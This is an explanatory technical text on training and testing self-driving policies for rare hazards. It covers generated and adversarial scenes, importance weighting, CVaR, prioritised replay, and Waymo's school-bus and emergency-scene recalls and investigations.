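Designers who can't find enough hazards can create them. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, take only the road maps from driving datasets and fill them with generated traffic. A scene can include clusters of crashed cars, construction zones, parked vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The simulator also varies the traffic signals, the vehicles' sizes and handling, and the reward weights between episodes. It runs 1.3 million agent steps a second on one graphics processor, so a hazard placed in 1 percent of scenes soon appears thousands of times.

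Policies trained this way, without human driving data, scored highest on both a standard set of nuPlan scenes and InterPlan, a set of unusual situations built by hand on nuPlan's maps. According to Wu and colleagues, no fully learned policy had done this before. The simulator, the training method and the generated scenes all contributed to that result, so it doesn't measure the value of the added hazards alone. The method also covers only hazards that someone thought to program. The examples in the paper's introduction don't include school buses or ambulances.

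Hu and colleagues instead train a second network to make existing scenes more dangerous for the current policy. The network receives a description of the scene and the policy's internal representation of it, then picks the eight road users that seem to matter most. It can change their speeds and when they appear, and it can shift the ego vehicle's starting state. The policy then drives both the original and the altered scene, and the network learns from the difference in threat between them.

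The threat at each step is a number from 0 to 1 that combines time to collision, distance to others, distance to the road edge, collisions and road departures. Hu and colleagues average only the most threatening steps, since a few dangerous moments would disappear in the average of a whole drive. If C is that average and V is the typical change in threat from one step to the next, the threat of the drive is

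threat = C × (1 + βV) / (1 + β)

where β sets how much sudden changes count. In one example, the network altered a car cutting in and raised the threat by 0.11. The most threatening scenes go into a store, and training draws on that store more often as the policy improves.

On the synthetic scenes of NAVSIM's hard split, the trained policy avoided at-fault collisions in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with 94.5 percent for the best earlier entry in the comparison. It stayed on the road slightly less often than that entry (93.7 percent versus 94.2 percent). The paper reports no progress score, so the policy could be safer mainly because it drives less.

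The paper's evidence for the method itself is weaker. During training, the policy reached a given collision reward after about half the driving that ordinary PPO needed. But a table meant to isolate the effect of each component can't be trusted, because its figures for ordinary PPO, random scene changes and a version that ignores the policy are identical to those of three other teams' planners in the leaderboard table.

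A network that searches for threatening scenes can also raise the threat by creating a crash that no driver could avoid, and the policy learns little from such a scene. Limiting the size of each change makes this less likely. A designer can also test each altered scene with a rule-based planner that is given the other cars' exact movements, and discard the scene if the planner can't get through it.

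### Correcting for oversampling

Adding hazards makes the average score misleading, because the test no longer has the same mix of scenes as real driving. Importance weighting corrects this by giving each scene a weight equal to its frequency in real driving divided by its frequency in the test. The corrected failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed scenes divided by the total number of scenes in the test.

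Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 10,000 real scenes, and the designer builds a test of 1,000 scenes in which a pedestrian steps out in 100. The policy hits the pedestrian in 20 of those 100 scenes and has no other crashes.

| | Pedestrian scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of the test | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 0.001 | 1.11 |
| Crashes in the test | 20 of 100 | 0 of 900 |

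The uncorrected crash rate is 2 percent, but the corrected rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 scenes. A tester who sampled scenes at random would need about a million to see 20 crashes.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues applied this idea to whole drives in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted each result by how likely those manoeuvres are in normal traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

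The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the real frequency. If pedestrians actually step out in 1 scene in 1,000, the true rate is ten times higher than the calculated one. Weighting also cannot account for a hazard that the test leaves out completely.

The saving also applies only to the hazard that the designer added. In the example, one crash in an ordinary scene would raise the estimated rate from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 900, because ordinary scenes have a large weight. Even if 900 ordinary scenes produced no crashes, the true crash rate in such scenes could still be 0.3 percent. A tester can therefore measure the policy's response to pedestrians precisely and still know little about its overall crash rate.

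In training, leaving out the weights has much the same effect as raising the penalty. If pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often as they really do, hitting them counts 1,000 times as much relative to progress in ordinary scenes, and the policy may learn to crawl past everyone at the kerb. Some designers will want part of that effect because their collision penalty was too small. They should record both the penalty and the oversampling factor, since the effective penalty is the product of the two.

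Oversampling can also change which planner scores highest. In the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, the self-play policy outscored PDM in busy scenes and PDM led in random scenes, whichever kind of traffic was used. In a test that mixed the two sets and used formula-driven traffic, the self-play policy would score higher if busy scenes made up more than about 18 percent of the test. A benchmark built from hard scenes should therefore report results on ordinary ones separately.

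### Hazards lost in the average

Even when hazards do appear, the policy that handles them worse can have the higher average score. Suppose one policy crashes in 5 of 1,000 rollouts, scoring zero each time, and scores 0.965 in the rest. Its average is about 0.96. A second policy that never crashes and scores 0.95 every time ranks lower.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages only the worst outcomes. If q is the score that marks off the lowest share α of rollouts, then

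CVaR = the expected score, given that the score is at or below q

The table shows how the comparison changes as α shrinks.

| Rollouts averaged | Policy with five crashes | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Worst 500 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| Worst 100 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| Worst 10 | 0.482 | 0.950 |
| Worst 5 | 0 | 0.950 |

The measure needs a lot of data because, at α = 1 percent, it uses only the worst 1 percent of rollouts. Averaging over the worst 1,000 takes 100,000 rollouts, and in a training batch of 200, only two count. For the policy that crashes on average once in 200 rollouts, the measured value would be 0.965 in the 37 percent of batches with no crash, 0.48 in the 37 percent with one crash, and 0 in the rest, which have two or more. This variation between batches makes training unstable.

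CVaR can also favour a car that doesn't move. Standing still on a clear road gives a PDMS of 0.583 every time, so its CVaR is also 0.583, higher than the moving car's 0.482. Most designers would therefore combine CVaR with the ordinary average, so that progress in the other 99 percent of rollouts still counts.

The choice of α matters too. A hazard that causes a crash in 1 rollout in 100,000 lowers the average of the worst 1 percent by only a thousandth. If every crash scores zero, that average is also zero once more than 1 percent of rollouts crash, so it can't distinguish a bad policy from a much worse one. For a known hazard, it is simpler to report the pass rate in the scenes that contain it. CVaR is more useful for failures that nobody has categorized yet.

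### Replaying rare experience

A training method can also reuse the few dangerous moments it has. Li and Okhrin noticed that their measure of risk to road users was near zero almost all the time, with occasional spikes, so a policy that learned from randomly chosen past steps seldom saw one. They used prioritised experience replay, which stores past steps and picks those that the critic predicted badly more often. The chance of picking step i is

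Pᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α

where pᵢ is the size of the prediction error and α here sets how strongly the method favours large errors. Li and Okhrin combine the errors for reward and for risk, and give more weight to risk when its error is larger.

Suppose the store holds 1,000 steps, and the 10 dangerous ones have errors ten times as large as the rest. With α = 1, they make up 9.2 percent of the steps picked instead of 1 percent. The method multiplies each step's influence by (1 / NPᵢ)^β, where N is the number of stored steps. At β = 1, this importance weight cancels the oversampling. Dangerous steps still appear about nine times as often as under uniform sampling, but each has about a ninth of the influence, so the policy gets a steadier signal from them. Earlier in training, β is below 1, so the dangerous steps have more total influence than they would under uniform sampling.

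The policies were trained on 1,300 recorded scenes and tested on 75 others. The table gives the average risk to other road users. A lower cost limit means training allowed less total risk.

| Cost limit | With prioritised replay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |

Replay lowered the risk at all three limits, and by more than half at the strictest. But the spread around each average is about as large as the average itself, and there were only 75 scenes. When the policy counted only the risk to its own car, replay raised the risk to others from 0.128 to 0.157 at the middle limit. Replay also can't supply a hazard that never occurred in training.

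Designers can lose the hardest cases again when they collect a policy's failures. In the correction stage of RefineDrive, Sun and colleagues discard a collision if they can't locate the other road user in the front camera image. They also assign no corrected path if their search of human paths finds no safe one. Both rules keep misleading examples out of training, but a collision with a cyclist arriving from the side may produce no correction. Designers who filter failures should count the scenes they remove and keep them for testing.

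### Hazards without a term in the score

Robotaxis have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, a violation that PDMS, EPDMS, nuPlan's score and CARLA's score all omit. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

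That December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. The software was designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classed the car as an obstruction that should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations, all within 51 days, and no collisions. If every vehicle drove daily, that is about one citation per 13,000 vehicle-days.

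Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a case from January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

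In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

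Emergency scenes are another case. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It added that such scenes are "not rare". CARLA's penalty for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle might cover blocking an ambulance, but not driving into a scene where the fire engine has already parked.

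Two more recalls involved different hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that entered motorway construction zones, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On one day in May, seven of them drove between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it.

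None of these documents describes how Waymo trains its software or scores it in simulation, so they are not evidence that a term missing from the score caused any of these events. In the January case, a person gave the wrong answer. The documents do show which situations a score should be able to grade. Crash counts won't reveal these situations. In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and points out that such figures leave out cars passing school buses and blocking emergency crews.

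The school bus recall also shows why adding a term to the score may not be enough. The cars stopped correctly but then set off too early. In a four-second rollout, a car that waits for the children looks the same as one that would leave after five seconds. The test has to last until the bus switches off its lights, and the penalty for moving early has to outweigh any reward for progress or for clearing the way. A designer can turn each reported incident into a set of test scenes with different positions, lighting and traffic, and require every new version of the policy to pass them regardless of its average score.
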